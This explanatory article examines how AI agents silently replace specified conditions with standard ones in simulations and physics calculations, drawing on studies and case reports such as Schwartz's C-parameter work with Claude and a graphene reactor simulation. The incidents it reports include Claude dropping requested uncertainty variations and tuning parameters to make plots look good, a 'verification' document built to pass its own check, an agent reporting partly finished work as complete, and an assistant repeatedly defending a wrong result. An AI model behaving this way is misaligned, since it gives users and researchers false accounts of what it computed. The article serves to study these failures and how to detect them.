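# When AI agents replace specified conditions with standard ones in engineering and science

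## What it means to replace a specified condition with a standard one

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by writing code, running programs and reading their output. Engineers and scientists use agents to set up simulations, convert data, program laboratory robots, repeat published analyses and look up building rules. These tasks come with particular conditions, such as a unit, a flow rate, an unusual sign convention or the edition of the building code that applies to a particular building. Sometimes the agent uses the standard condition instead of the specified one, the program runs normally, and the agent doesn't mention the change in its report.

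A *specified condition* is a value, unit, boundary condition, convention, protocol step or rule that the user states in the request. (A boundary condition describes the edges of a simulated domain, such as a fixed support or the velocity of gas at an inlet.) A *default* is the usual condition in textbooks, software or training data, which applies when nobody asks for anything else. *Silent substitution* means replacing a specified condition with another without an error message or any mention in the report. Defaults are common because they are usually right, so a result based on the wrong one tends to look normal.

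A substitution is silent if the agent's report omits it, whether or not it does any damage. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from molecular dynamics, where a program moves atoms forward in small steps of time. A user asks for steps of 2 femtoseconds. If the agent sets 1 femtosecond instead, the run wastes computing time but the physics remains correct. At 3 femtoseconds the run finishes with corrupted thermodynamics, and at 10 it crashes. The paper classifies errors by their consequences, so it calls only the 3-femtosecond case a "silent error". Under the definition used here, the harmless 1-femtosecond run is also a silent substitution if the agent's report omits the change.

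### The four records of a task

A task of this kind leaves four records: the request, the encoded setup (the input file, script or query the agent writes), the run (what the program computed, with its logs and output), and the agent's report of the result. A condition can be lost at any of the three steps from one record to the next.

When turning a request into a simulation setup, an agent may start from a worked example and keep too much of it. *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (2026), a study of agents for computer-aided engineering, lists as a failure mode that the agent adopts every setting of the closest tutorial and misses boundary conditions that the special instructions imply. The simulation program cannot detect this error. In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (2026), Song, Liu and colleagues demonstrate this with a substance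 that diffuses around a cavity whose wall should let nothing through. They replaced the sealed wall with an absorbing one, and the simulation ran to completion and produced a plausible picture of a different problem.

A condition can also appear in the setup but be missing from the run. *SilentProbe* (2026), a study of the web services that agents call as tools, records queries with a filter such as "information_security" that returned zero rows because the service did not recognise the term. The agent had specified the filter, but the intended search never took place. Software also fills in conditions that the setup omits. In MOOSE, the open-source simulation platform that Song and colleagues studied, an edge with no boundary condition in the input file behaves as a sealed wall in many common problems. An agent that leaves out a requested outflow in such a problem therefore simulates a wall,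 although the input file does not mention one.

An agent's report can misdescribe what the agent ran. In *Jas* (2026), the developer of a software project built with the coding agent Claude Code describes occasions when the agent reported a task as complete after only partly implementing it. An agent can likewise describe a simulation in the words of the request when the input file specifies a different condition. A user who reads only the report would then think the requested condition had been used.

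### A beam with the wrong supports

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to analyse a beam 6 m long under a uniform load of 10 kN per metre, on simple supports. A simple support holds the end of the beam up and lets it rotate. The agent starts from an example file in which both ends are fixed, meaning that they can neither move nor rotate, and it leaves them that way. (In many textbooks the simple support is the standard case. The default here comes from the example file.)

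The formulas for both beams are standard. In them, w is the load per metre, L is the span, and EI is the bending stiffness, which is assumed to be 10,000 kN·m² in the last row.

| Quantity | Simple supports (requested) | Fixed ends (encoded) |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction at each end | wL/2 = 30 kN | wL/2 = 30 kN |
| Bending moment at each end | 0 | wL²/12 = 30 kNm |
| Bending moment at midspan | wL²/8 = 45 kNm | wL²/24 = 15 kNm |
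| Deflection at midspan | 5wL⁴/(384EI) = 16.9 mm | wL⁴/(384EI) = 3.4 mm |

The total load is 60 kN and the two reactions add up to 60 kN, so the force balance passes for either beam. The moment balance also passes, since the two end moments of the fixed beam are equal and opposite. Both beams also satisfy equilibrium of each half, which requires moments totalling 45 kNm. The simply supported beam carries all 45 kNm at midspan, while the fixed beam carries 15 kNm at midspan and 30 kNm at the support. These checks are all correct, but none depends on whether the ends can rotate.

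The error is on the unsafe side. The largest moment in the fixed beam is 30 kNm, but if an engineer sizes a uniform steel beam for that figure, the beam in the building will carry 45 kNm, 50% more. It will also deflect five times as much as predicted. Whether anyone notices depends on which numbers the agent reports. An end moment of 30 kNm would reveal the mistake, because a simple support carries no moment, but nothing would look odd in a report that listed only the reactions, the midspan moment and the deflection.

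### Verification, validation and fidelity to the request

The fixed beam passes most of the long-established checks engineers use to decide whether to trust a simulation. *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), teaching material from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, defines verification as establishing the mathematical correctness and numerical accuracy of a computed result. Engineers do this by testing the program on a problem with a known exact solution and by estimating the numerical error in the case at hand, commonly by repeating the calculation on finer and finer grids. The beam passes both checks, since handbooks give its exact solution and its midspan moment settles at 15 kNm as the grid gets finer.

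A numerical solver converges when it reaches a stable solution, and it can do so with equations other than the intended ones. Convergence therefore doesn't show that the solver used the right equations.

Validation means checking that the equations describe reality. ASME defines it as comparing the model with observations of the real system, under the conditions in which the model is meant to be used. A laboratory could clamp a steel beam at both ends, load it and measure a deflection of 3.4 mm, but this would validate the model only for clamped beams. NASA's handbook on models and simulations (2026) counts boundary values as part of the mathematical model, along with the equations and initial conditions. By that definition, the agent has built a sound model of a different beam from the one specified.

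Validation could cover the gap, because both organisations tie it to intended use. Measurements on the actual beam, with its actual supports, would show 16.9 mm where the model predicts 3.4 mm. But a design calculation normally comes before there is a beam to measure. NASA's handbook also requires a record that traces input data to their source, which could expose a wrong load. It might not expose a wrong support, because the handbook separates input data from the model's mathematics and structure, and a support type arguably belongs with the mathematics, where nobody would look for its source. Song and colleagues argue that verification and validation both rest on the assumption that the input file contains the equations its author intended. That assumption is easier to accept when the engineer who wants the calculation also writes the file.

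"Verification" has another meaning that is closer to the missing question of whether what the agent set up agrees with what the user asked for. In systems engineering, according to NASA's guidance, verifying a product means showing that it conforms to its requirements. But this meaning applies to a finished product, such as a valve or a flight computer, and people who verify a simulation usually mean the mathematical sense. *Fidelity* to the request is a less ambiguous term for this agreement.

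Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026), in *Reliability by Architecture*, build this distinction into an agent system for simulating the underground storage of carbon dioxide. Their checks fall into kinds that the beam can illustrate:

- An *admissibility check* tests whether a setup is physically and numerically permissible. The beam needs a positive stiffness and enough supports to stay in place. A beam on a single roller would fail. Fixed ends pass.
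- A *conservation check* tests whether mass, energy or force balances in the computed result. The reactions add up to the load, so the fixed beam passes again.
- A *fidelity check* compares the setup or the result with the request. On the setup, it looks at whether the ends can rotate. On the result, it looks for a moment of zero at each end and finds 30 kNm. The fixed beam fails both comparisons.

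Only the fidelity check uses the request. The main difficulty in designing one is getting a correct reading of the request to compare against.

Song and colleagues measured how often a setup runs and still fails such a comparison. They gave language models 220 simulation requests, each with a reference input written by an expert, and compared the equations in the generated files with those in the references. For three models, between 41% and 60% of the files that ran contradicted the reference in at least one place. Among newer models, the share was 68% for GPT-6 Sol and 30% for GPT-6.1 Terra. The researchers could compare solutions for 63 of the contradicting files, and 56 of these were off by more than 1%, compared with 6 of 48 files that passed every check. The results show that a successful run is poor evidence that a file matches the request, but they do not measure how often agents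 silently substitute conditions. The models wrote each file in a single call, without the chance to run it and revise, and the count includes plain mistakes as well as familiar conditions used in place of requested ones.

### Unstated choices, invented facts and gamed tests

Other failures resemble silent substitution but call for different remedies. In an *unstated choice*, the agent fills in a condition that the request left open and doesn't say so. For example, if the engineer never mentions the beam's own weight and the agent ignores it, the agent hasn't overridden a specified condition.

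Lie, Møyner and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Scientific Simulation*, describe one such choice in a simulation of water displacing oil in a reservoir. The user had told the agent to state all its assumptions, and the agent kept a log of them, but it never considered whether the fluids were compressible. Its code used the simulator's default, which was compressible, so neither the log nor the technical report that the agent wrote from the finished model mentioned compressibility. A fresh agent, asked to rebuild the simulation from that report, set the compressibility to zero. In the original, oil and water had formed a mixed, patchy pattern, while in the rebuilt version the denser water sank and ran along the bottom layer. Lie and colleagues treat both versions as admissible readings of an incomplete description. They add that people also leave choices unreported. When 18 teams simulated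 a carefully specified carbon storage problem, unreported setup choices influenced the results at least as much as the documented ones.

An *invented fact* has no source. In the *Jas* account, the agent confidently presented file names and functions that did not exist. A default, by contrast, is something real, such as a fixed-end beam, for which the formula wL²/24 is correct. A reviewer who looks up each statement in a handbook will therefore find nothing wrong.

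Deliberate gaming of a test differs in its aim. Suppose the engineer also sets a deflection limit of 1/360 of the span, or 16.7 mm. The simply supported beam deflects 16.9 mm, just over the limit. An agent that fixes the ends to get under the limit is gaming the test, but it produces the same input file as an agent that copied the supports from an example, so the file alone is not enough to tell which happened. Better evidence would come from the agent's recorded reasoning, the order of its edits, or experiments that repeat the task without the limit.

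Real incidents can be hard to classify for the same reason. While Taverniers and colleagues were developing their system, it regenerated a whole input file to clear some warnings about scheduled events. The new file produced no warnings, but it also lacked the event that drove the solver, so the simulator exited without computing a single time step. This could be called a substitution, a gamed error check or a clumsy repair. The researchers treat it as a repair that went too far and do not claim it was intentional.

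A single incident can also belong to two kinds. In 12% of the silent failures in *SilentProbe*, a lost condition led the agent to include a fabricated figure in its answer.

Even a full set of files may not show where a value came from. Taverniers and colleagues list six possible origins: the request, the language model's inference, retrieved examples, fixed rules, simulator defaults and accompanying data. Their own system does not link every value to one of these. Readers can still check whether the user stated the condition, whether the setup or the run departs from it, and whether the report mentions the departure, even if they don't know the cause.

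### The kind of evidence available

Most of the evidence comes from research studies that give models prepared tasks and compare the results with a reference, and from first-hand accounts by people who built or used an agent. There are few public reports of harm in the field. The studies can provide rates, but only for the tasks and models they tested. Their references can also contain errors. Song and colleagues had to correct 38 terms in 34 of their 220 expert files.

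First-hand accounts include details that a benchmark leaves out, such as how long an error went unnoticed and what exposed it. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) documents how a researcher with no training in fluid mechanics built a reactor simulation with two AI assistants. It coined the terms "false summit", for a simulation that converges and looks plausible but contains the wrong physics, and "silent drift", for an unverified value that passes from one stage of the work to the next. Neither produces a solver error. Because the account covers only one project, it cannot show how common these failures are.

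Both kinds of evidence depend on someone comparing the work with an independent standard. In ordinary use there may be no reference solution or second calculation, and a beam too weak for its full load may stand for years if it never carries that load. Having few reports of harm is therefore weak evidence that silent substitution is rare in practice.

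## A particle physics calculation that reverted to textbook conventions

In December 2025 Matthew Schwartz, a theoretical physicist at Harvard, supervised the model Claude Opus 4.5 through a research calculation in particle physics. Claude kept reverting from the calculation's non-standard conventions to the textbook ones. In *Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026), a guest post on the website of Claude's developer, Anthropic, he writes that this happened "even if you force it to write the conventions down".

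Schwartz used only text prompts in Claude Code. He didn't edit files or paste in his own calculations, though he passed on work by two other models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0. The three models drew up a plan, which Claude broke into 102 tasks. The project took two weeks and more than 110 drafts. Schwartz had picked a problem at the level of a second-year graduate student that he was confident he could solve himself, so that he could check every step.

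When an electron and a positron collide, they can produce a spray of particles. The C-parameter describes the shape of the spray with a number between 0 (two back-to-back jets) and 1 (particles spread evenly in all directions). Three particles can reach 3/4 at most, so the simplest prediction drops abruptly to zero there, and the next approximation grows without limit just above that point. Schwartz wanted to sum the terms that cause this to all orders, a procedure called resummation, which turns the break into a smooth "Sudakov shoulder".

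### Why writing a convention down may not be enough

A convention in physics is a choice that does not affect the predictions as long as it is used throughout the calculation. *Agentic Diagrammatica* (Menzo, Roman and colleagues, 2026) lists several conventions that vary across the particle physics literature, including the sign pattern used for space and time and the normalisation of the matrices that describe the strong force.

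Schwartz gives no example of a particular reversion, but the matrices show what one could do. With the usual normalisation, a factor called C_F equals 4/3 and the strength of the strong force is about 0.118. With the alternative, C_F is 8/3 and the strength is 0.059, so their product is the same. The height of the drop at C = 3/4 is proportional to that product and is about 0.14 in either convention. If a user specifies the second convention and the agent reverts to C_F = 4/3 halfway through but keeps the strength at 0.059, the height comes out at 0.07. Algebra software raises no error, because every line of algebra is still correct and the software has no record of which convention applies.

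*PRBench* (2026), a benchmark for reproducing published physics papers, describes agents making similar changes. They replace a paper's formulation with a more modern or more common one, and the resulting code mixes incompatible definitions.

Menzo and colleagues suggest why long derivations are vulnerable. Even for a particle that decays into two others, they count about 15 places where the code has to make the right choice, many of them dependent on convention. If each choice independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, the whole calculation is right only 46% of the time. The 5% is assumed rather than measured, but the example shows how small error rates compound. They also argue that a long reference document helps little, because the model still has to find the right line and apply it at each of those places. That would fit Schwartz's experience, although they did not test it on his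 project.

Their own system takes most of these choices away from the agent. The agent fills in a short description of the process, and a program with fixed conventions does the algebra. This prevents drift, but it limits the agent to calculations the designers foresaw, and a user who needs another convention still has to convert the result. *StringQFT* (2026), a textbook resource that agents can search, is less restrictive. An agent can look up a declared convention just before calculating and return the relevant passage with its answer.

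### Instructions that Claude replaced

Some of the errors Schwartz describes went against his requests. The clearest example is a plot with an uncertainty band. A resummed prediction depends on three energy scales that the physicist must choose: a hard scale for the initial collision, a jet scale for the narrow sprays and a soft scale for low-energy radiation. An exact calculation would give the same answer for any choice, so physicists vary the scales and use the spread to estimate what their approximation leaves out.

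Schwartz asked for a band that included all three variations. Claude judged the hard variations too large and dropped them, then adjusted the curve to smooth it. The plot looked great to Schwartz at first. In the published paper, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (Schwartz, 2026), the hard scale ranges from half to twice the collision energy, and the band extends about 15–20% either side of the prediction near the shoulder.

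Varying all three scales is the default in this field, and Claude silently departed from it to get a better-looking plot. This substitution was closer to gaming a test than to reverting to a default. Schwartz also found that Claude had been adjusting parameters elsewhere to make plots agree, instead of looking for the underlying mistakes.

The simplified formulas are closer to the convention problem. Schwartz gave Claude a guide for coding a more accurate version of the resummation, and Claude replaced formulas from the paper with simpler ones that followed the pattern of other examples. One of them multiplied the terms that grow without limit by a damping factor. When the damping factor is 1, this formula gives back the original terms, as a correct formula should, but so would any formula that multiplies them by a factor equal to 1, as Claude conceded after hours of debugging. Close to the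 shoulder, the damping factor goes to zero and so does the whole prediction, whereas the published formula meets the height of 0.14 on the other side.

### Mistakes in the physics

The most serious error was in the factorization formula, on which all the later results depended. This formula splits the prediction into a hard function for the production of three energetic particles, a jet function for the spray around each of them, and a soft function for low-energy radiation. Claude had copied something from a different physical system without modifying it. Schwartz didn't spot this right away because the formula looked natural, and he needed hours to verify that it was the problem. He then told Claude that the formula's "collinear sector", which describes the jets, was wrong and that Claude had to derive a new jet function. Claude did so and corrected the formula.

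Schwartz doesn't name the other system. A likely candidate is thrust or heavy jet mass, two other measures of a spray's shape. He and two colleagues had treated both in an earlier paper, and reviewing that paper was the first task in Claude's plan. The jet functions for those measures depend only on the total mass of each jet. The jet function for the C-parameter also depends on the direction in which a jet splits. A split within the plane of the three jets adds nothing, and one at right angles to the plane adds the most.

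Claude also asserted, without deriving it, that soft radiation raises the C-parameter in proportion to its energy. Only the momentum out of the plane contributes, and it enters as a square. These were ordinary mistakes, because nobody had told Claude which jet function or soft contribution to use, and working them out was the task. Still, the copied formula resembles silent substitution, since Claude used a familiar case in place of the one it was given.

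The stray log(4π) is a different sort of mistake, and it involves a *subtraction convention*. Many integrals in quantum field theory are infinite in four dimensions. Physicists therefore calculate them in slightly fewer dimensions, where the infinity shows up as a term 1/ε that grows as ε shrinks to zero. A simple result might look like this:

1/ε − γ + ln 4π + ln(μ²/m²)

Here γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577, m is a mass and μ is an arbitrary energy scale. The physicist then subtracts the infinite term, and the convention settles which finite constants go with it. Minimal subtraction (MS) removes only 1/ε. The modified version, MS-bar, also removes −γ + ln 4π. The two results differ by

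ln 4π − γ = 2.531 − 0.577 = 1.954.

If μ equals m, MS leaves 1.954 and MS-bar leaves zero. Both conventions are legitimate because the strength of the force changes to compensate. A value of 0.118 in MS-bar corresponds to roughly 0.103 in MS. A calculation goes wrong if it combines the constant from one convention with the strength from the other. A calculation that removes γ but leaves ln 4π is off by 2.53 and matches neither convention.

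According to Schwartz, none of the three models seemed to know how to use MS-bar correctly. MS-bar is the usual choice in this field, so the models left the logarithm in because they failed to carry out the textbook convention, not because they substituted a textbook convention for an unusual one.

### How Schwartz found the errors

By 22 December the draft looked professional, but when Schwartz read it and questioned a term containing ln 3, Claude admitted that it had been "masking the problem". When he asked it to compare the draft with Claude's notes, it often found formulas that didn't match. General requests to look for mistakes were less useful. After a few days Claude reported that it could find no more, but the wrong factorization formula was still in the paper.

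Schwartz then led Claude through the field's standard cross-checks, and each one exposed bugs in the equations or the code. One was renormalization-group invariance, which requires the dependence on the arbitrary scale μ to cancel between the hard, jet and soft functions. The published values show how this check could catch a jet function copied from thrust. Each function's dependence on μ includes a multiple of ln 3 that comes from the angles between the jets. In suitable units, these multiples are −2 for the hard function, −4 for the jet functions combined and +2 for the soft function. The jet and soft values must add up to the hard value, and −4 + 2 = −2. The jet functions for thrust have no ln 3 term, so with them the sum would be 0 + 2 = 2 and the check would fail.

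The consistency check can fail only if someone has calculated the soft function independently. If someone instead chooses the soft value to make the sum work, the check will always pass. One of Claude's "verification" documents did something like this, describing coefficients as "constructed to satisfy" the consistency condition. After Schwartz objected, Claude agreed that this was not a verification.

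Fixed-order limits are harder to satisfy by adjusting the resummed formula, because the physicist expands it to a fixed number of terms and checks them against a known outside result. The published formula reproduces coefficients that Catani and Webber derived in 1997, and it agrees with a separate simulation program. With the thrust jet functions in place of the correct ones, one of those coefficients would have been −4.6 instead of 7.8.

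Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check Claude's detailed calculations. The models caught errors in each other's work, and GPT solved the hardest integral. He took agreement among all three as a good sign, but when he went through the calculations himself, he found terms that all three had missed, as in the log(4π) problem. Comparing answers works better when at least one of them is right. In *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026), a Gemini model working on a physics olympiad problem repeatedly gave a force an extra minus sign, perhaps because it had seen so many problems about springs. Whenever it combined a wrong solution with a correct one, it got the sign right.

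### The finished paper and newer models

In January 2026 the project produced a paper with a new factorization theorem. Schwartz takes full responsibility for its content. He estimates that the work would have taken him three to five months without AI, and concludes that Claude sped up his research tenfold. This is one person's estimate, but the two weeks include the time he spent finding and correcting the errors. Finishing that quickly also depended on his ability to recognise a wrong jet function.

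Physicists have since reported successes on harder problems. Physics World's *AI model helps physics Nobel laureate out of a decade-old mathematical jam* describes how two theorists used Claude to solve a problem they had been stuck on for ten years. In August 2026, 4gravitons' *It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field*, a blog post by a former specialist in the mathematics of particle collisions, named a "nine-loop" calculation as an example of what AI would have to do to be meaningful in that field. Claude has since completed one, and 4gravitons later doubted that this would have been possible six months earlier. These results show how much more the models can do, but a successful calculation doesn't show that the model kept to the specified conventions, since Schwartz's calculation also succeeded even though the model had reverted to textbook ones along the way.

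More direct evidence comes from *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested 39 models on 75 problems in quantum field theory and sorted the wrong answers by cause. Twelve models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, scored above 95%. One category of failure was "strong-prior errors", in which a model used a familiar formula or convention in place of the one in the problem or its own derivation. These made up 23.4% of failures among the stronger half of the models and 13.4% among the rest.

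Strong-prior errors make up a larger share of the stronger models' failures, but those models fail much less. Combined with the accuracy scores, the figures imply that these errors occurred in about 1% of the stronger models' answers and about 4% of the others'. So the problem persists in newer models, but at a lower rate.

In one example, the model Kimi K3 derived the correct expression for a charge, then multiplied it by a constant to match the conventional normalisation, although the problem specified a different one. Its answer mentioned the rescaling, so a careful reader could have caught the error. The problems in the test are short and self-contained, and a model that follows an unusual convention for one question may still stop following it during a project of 102 tasks.

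## A graphene reactor simulation with the wrong inlet velocity and transport equation

Schwartz could recognise a wrong jet function because he knew the physics, but the researcher in Chiang and He's study came from electrical engineering and had no such knowledge. In April and May 2026, this researcher used two assistants, GPT (version 5.4, later 5.5) and Claude Opus 4.6, to simulate a reactor that grows graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The project record covers 71 prompts and the errors the researcher had to correct, including an inlet velocity four times too high and a transport equation that holds only when the gas density is constant.

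### The reactor and its six stages

The reactor is a horizontal tube 60 cm long and 2.54 cm wide, with a strip of copper foil inside. Argon, hydrogen and methane enter at room temperature and about a thousandth of atmospheric pressure. A furnace heats the middle 40 cm to 1273 K, and methane breaks down on the copper there, leaving carbon. The heated gas is about 970 K hotter than at the inlet, so it takes up more than four times the volume.

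The researcher worked in MOOSE and tried three ways of prompting. A single prompt for the whole simulation never produced a converging run with either assistant. Some MOOSE problems are easier. When three models wrote MOOSE files for Song and colleagues, between 41% and 66% of the files ran. When a run doesn't converge, the user can at least tell that something is wrong.

In the other two approaches, the researcher built the model in six stages. One approach used only the geometry and process parameters. The other added four written instructions, which Chiang and He call directives, drawn from published research. The researcher set a numerical criterion before each stage and moved on only when the output met it.

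| Stage | What it adds | Criterion for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Temperature | 300 K at both ends, 1273 K in the heated zone |
| 2 | Methane transport without a reaction | No false drop in methane anywhere |
| 3 | Gas flow | Speed at the centre is twice the inlet speed, within 1% |
| 4 | Heat and flow together | Gas speeds up in line with its falling density |
| 5 | Transport with varying density, without a reaction | Mass balances within 1%, and methane stays uniform |
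| 6 | Growth and etching on the copper | Coverage stays between 0 and 1, methane balances within 0.3%, and switching off the reaction gives the Stage 5 result |

### An inlet velocity four times too high

The total gas flow was 100.5 sccm, or standard cubic centimetres per minute. This unit counts the volume that the gas would fill at 0 °C and atmospheric pressure (760 Torr). In the reactor the pressure is only 0.8 Torr and the inlet temperature is 300 K, so the same gas fills far more space:

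100.5 × (760 / 0.8) × (300 / 273) ≈ 104,900 cm³ per minute ≈ 1,750 cm³ per second

The tube's cross-section is π × 1.27² ≈ 5.07 cm². Dividing the flow by this area gives 345 cm per second, or 3.45 m/s.

At Stage 3, GPT set the inlet velocity to 14.6 m/s. Chiang and He don't explain where the number came from, but 3.45 × 1273/300 is 14.6, which is how fast the same gas would move at the furnace temperature. GPT probably used the temperature of the heated zone instead of the inlet temperature. At the cold inlet, 14.6 m/s corresponds to a flow of about 425 sccm.

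The model passed Stage 3 because the criterion concerned the shape of the flow. The speed at the centre is twice the inlet speed whether the gas enters at 3.45 m/s and reaches 6.9, or enters at 14.6 m/s and reaches 29.2. The next two criteria couldn't expose the error either. In Stage 4, the gas should speed up about 4.2 times as it heats, and it does so at either inlet speed. In Stage 5, mass can balance at any flow rate, much as the forces balanced on the beam with fixed ends.

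The Stage 3 criterion of twice the inlet speed is correct for a round tube, but the final models represented the reactor as a flat two-dimensional slice, for which the factor is 1.5. A criterion can become wrong when the geometry changes.

The error persisted through 13 prompts and was discovered in Stage 6. It is Chiang and He's main example of silent drift, and they now advise users to calculate the velocity by hand before accepting Stage 3. The calculation above starts from the flow rate, pressure and tube width in the request, so it is the kind of fidelity check that Taverniers and colleagues build into software.

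GPT also left the copper foil out of one of its models. This mistake was easier to find because the foil should split the flow into two fast streams, and the simulation didn't show them.

### How the wrong equation imitates a reaction

The transport equation describes how moving gas carries methane. Let Y be methane's share of the gas by mass, u the velocity and ρ the density. The operator div gives the net flow out of a small volume, so div(ρuY) is the mass of methane that the gas carries out of it. In the runs without directives, both assistants left out the density and used div(uY) instead.

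If the density is constant, the two expressions differ only by a constant factor. If the gas expands, they describe different physics. The product rule splits the simpler expression into two terms:

div(uY) = u·∇Y + Y div u

The first term is the change in methane's share along the flow. The second term is positive wherever the gas expands, even if no methane reacts. The correct expression has no such term in steady flow, because total mass is conserved. This means div(ρu) = 0, so div(ρuY) reduces to ρu·∇Y, and a uniform share of methane stays uniform if there is no reaction.

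With the wrong expression, Y has to fall as the gas expands in order to cancel the second term. Ignoring diffusion, the equation becomes

u·∇Y = −Y div u

The same equation describes a reaction that consumes methane in proportion to the amount present, with div u as the rate constant. Chiang and He put div u at roughly 100 per second in the heated zone. Without diffusion, the product uY would stay constant along the tube, so where the gas moves 4.2 times faster, the simulated methane share would drop to 24% of its inlet value even though nothing had consumed any methane.

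Diffusion changes the size of the effect. The simulation with the wrong term showed a 0.7% dip centred on the copper, where a real reaction would occur. When the advection term was effectively removed to get rid of the dip, methane fell by 73% over much of the tube, although an appendix attributes this fall to the wrong term itself. In the corrected models, real consumption changes methane's share by only about 0.01%, so even the smaller false dip was dozens of times larger than the real change.

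The source code in MOOSE's *INSFVScalarFieldAdvection.C* shows how the density was left out. Both assistants chose this component, which multiplies the velocity by whatever quantity the user supplies. It therefore calculates div(uY) when given Y instead of the ρY needed for the correct term. The assistants may have been following general advice, such as that in MOOSE's guide to gases of varying density, *Weakly Compressible Finite Volume Navier Stokes* (2022), though it is unknown whether either used it. The guide says most of the constant-density components can be adapted directly by replacing the constant density with a variable one, but this component has no density setting to replace.

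Repairing the error took several attempts. Both assistants tried to pass the density to the component, but MOOSE rejected the extra setting. GPT then wrote a wrapper that still called the same component internally. One of Claude's workarounds ran but left a mass error of 4.4%. The final fix treated ρY as the conserved quantity. Without a reaction, methane at the inlet and outlet then differed by less than 0.01%.

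Switching off the reaction is a good test for this error because any drop in methane must then be false. Chiang and He recommend comparing the inlet with the outlet, but this can understate the problem because the gas cools and contracts before it leaves, which reverses much of the false loss. The Stage 2 criterion is safer because it rules out a drop anywhere in the tube.

### Copper that filled with graphene in half a second

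The last stage tracks θ, the fraction of the copper that graphene covers. It grows as methane deposits carbon and shrinks as hydrogen etches it away:

dθ/dt = (deposition − etching) / Γ

Here Γ is the amount of carbon in a complete layer. Carbon attaches where the copper is still bare, so the deposition rate needs a factor of (1 − θ), which slows growth as graphene covers the foil. The etching rate needs a factor of θ because hydrogen can remove only graphene that has already formed.

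Experiments support this self-limiting behaviour. In *Large-Area Synthesis of High-Quality and Uniform Graphene Films on Copper Foils*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2009) found that films grown for more than an hour were similar to those grown for about 10 minutes. After much shorter growth times, the copper was usually still partly bare.

Claude had the directives in its prompt at this stage, and its model went through three faulty revisions. The first omitted the (1 − θ) factor and the etching. In the second, Claude applied the reaction to an internal boundary, where it had no effect, and calculated coverage from a fixed inlet value of methane instead of the local one. It also entered the molar mass of carbon as 12 kg/mol instead of 0.012, confusing grams with kilograms.

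In the third revision, Claude's code calculated the gas density incorrectly. The density of an ideal gas is pM/(RT), where p is the pressure, M the molar mass, R the gas constant and T the temperature, but the code used 1/M in place of M. For this mixture M is about 0.032 kg/mol, so this error alone would make the calculated density nearly 1,000 times too high. Chiang and He report that the error inflated the deposition rate, but their appendix says that it brought the reaction close to zero.

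In the third revision, graphene covered 98.5% of the copper after half a second. Chiang and He estimated that this was about 200 times too fast. Dividing Γ by the deposition rate gives a rough time for the foil to fill, which is about 90 seconds at the rate in the accepted Claude model and about 15 minutes at the rate in the accepted GPT models. The exact factor is therefore uncertain, but half a second is far too short in either case. The experiments by Li and colleagues also suggest this, because the copper took minutes to fill even at a methane pressure more than 100 times higher than in the simulated reactor.

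The simulation still converged, its coverage stayed between 0 and 1, and its mass balance was almost exact. The Stage 6 criteria didn't include how long the foil should take to fill.

### Claude's defence of the result

In each of the three revisions, Claude defended the result with the Damköhler number, which compares the speed of a reaction with the speed at which gas moves through the reactor. This reactor's number is well below 1, which means that the reaction is slow by comparison and uses little of the methane. That could explain why the amount of methane hardly changed along the tube, but it can't explain why the copper filled in half a second.

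When the researcher questioned the half-second result, Claude repeated its explanation. It gave a more detailed version after a second prompt, and after a third it framed the explanation differently but reached the same conclusion. Nobody found the errors until someone checked the equations and code by hand. Chiang and He call this pattern *confident misvalidation*. They argue that asking an assistant whether its own equations are complete is unreliable, because Claude responded to each challenge here with a more elaborate defence.

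GPT also gave a slow reaction as the explanation for the opposite symptom, when as much methane left the tube as entered it. The actual cause was an error in GPT's density formula, which had reduced the surface reaction almost to zero. An explanation that fits both a missing reaction and one that is 200 times too fast is little help in judging whether the code is right. A calculated filling time would have been more useful, because the simulation could have failed to match it.

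*Solver to System* (2026) tested whether models could tell physically valid simulation code from invalid code. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was allowed extended reasoning and correctly called code invalid, 21% of its explanations still made false claims about the code and 31% missed every actual cause, as graded by another language model. The newer Gemini 3.7 Flash reached the right verdict 93% of the time just by reading the code.

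A failed run on a fluid dynamics task in *OSWorld-Science* (2026), a benchmark in which agents operate scientific software, resembles Claude's defence. GPT-5.6 Terra saw a force of 0 newtons and concluded that its setup was correct. It then took a force of 1,272 newtons from a stored report without reconciling the two. The benchmark's analysis found that success depended on whether an agent reconsidered its setup when it saw an implausible value, not on how many checks it made. Among newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 passed all 14 fluid dynamics tasks and GPT-6 Astra passed 13.

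### Which errors contradicted the request

Chiang and He sort the failures into eight categories by technical cause. The last column below adds how each example relates to what the researcher asked for.

| Category | Example | Relation to the request |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | GPT leaves out the copper foil | Contradicts the stated geometry |
| Missing physics | Claude leaves out hydrogen etching | May contradict a directive |
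| Component mismatch | MOOSE rejects a density setting | Produces a visible error |
| Equation form | Both assistants use div(uY) | Unstated choice |
| Units and parameters | GPT sets the inlet velocity to 14.6 m/s | Miscalculation that contradicts the stated flow |
| Numerical stability | Coverage rises above 1 | Error in the numerical method |
| Coupling between modules | Claude's coverage model uses a fixed methane value | Programming error |
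| Confident misvalidation | Claude defends coverage in half a second | Concerns the explanation of the result |

By this classification, the transport equation is not a silent substitution in the runs without directives, because the researcher hadn't specified an equation. The temperatures in the request implied that the density would vary, but recognizing this took some knowledge of physics. The equation is still the clearest case of an assistant using a familiar form where it doesn't apply. GPT made a similar choice in Stage 4 with the Boussinesq approximation, a standard simplification for gases whose density varies only slightly.

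GPT's inlet velocity implied a different flow rate from the one the researcher had specified. If GPT used the furnace temperature by mistake, this was a calculation error, and there is no sign that it defaulted to a usual value. The molar mass in the wrong unit and the inverted density were also mistakes, since nobody would choose either as a default.

Whether Claude broke an explicit directive is harder to settle. The directives required it to:

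- include hydrogen in both activation and etching;
- use div(ρuY) for transport;
- calculate coverage with an equation that keeps it within bounds;
- let partial pressure govern how densely graphene starts to form.

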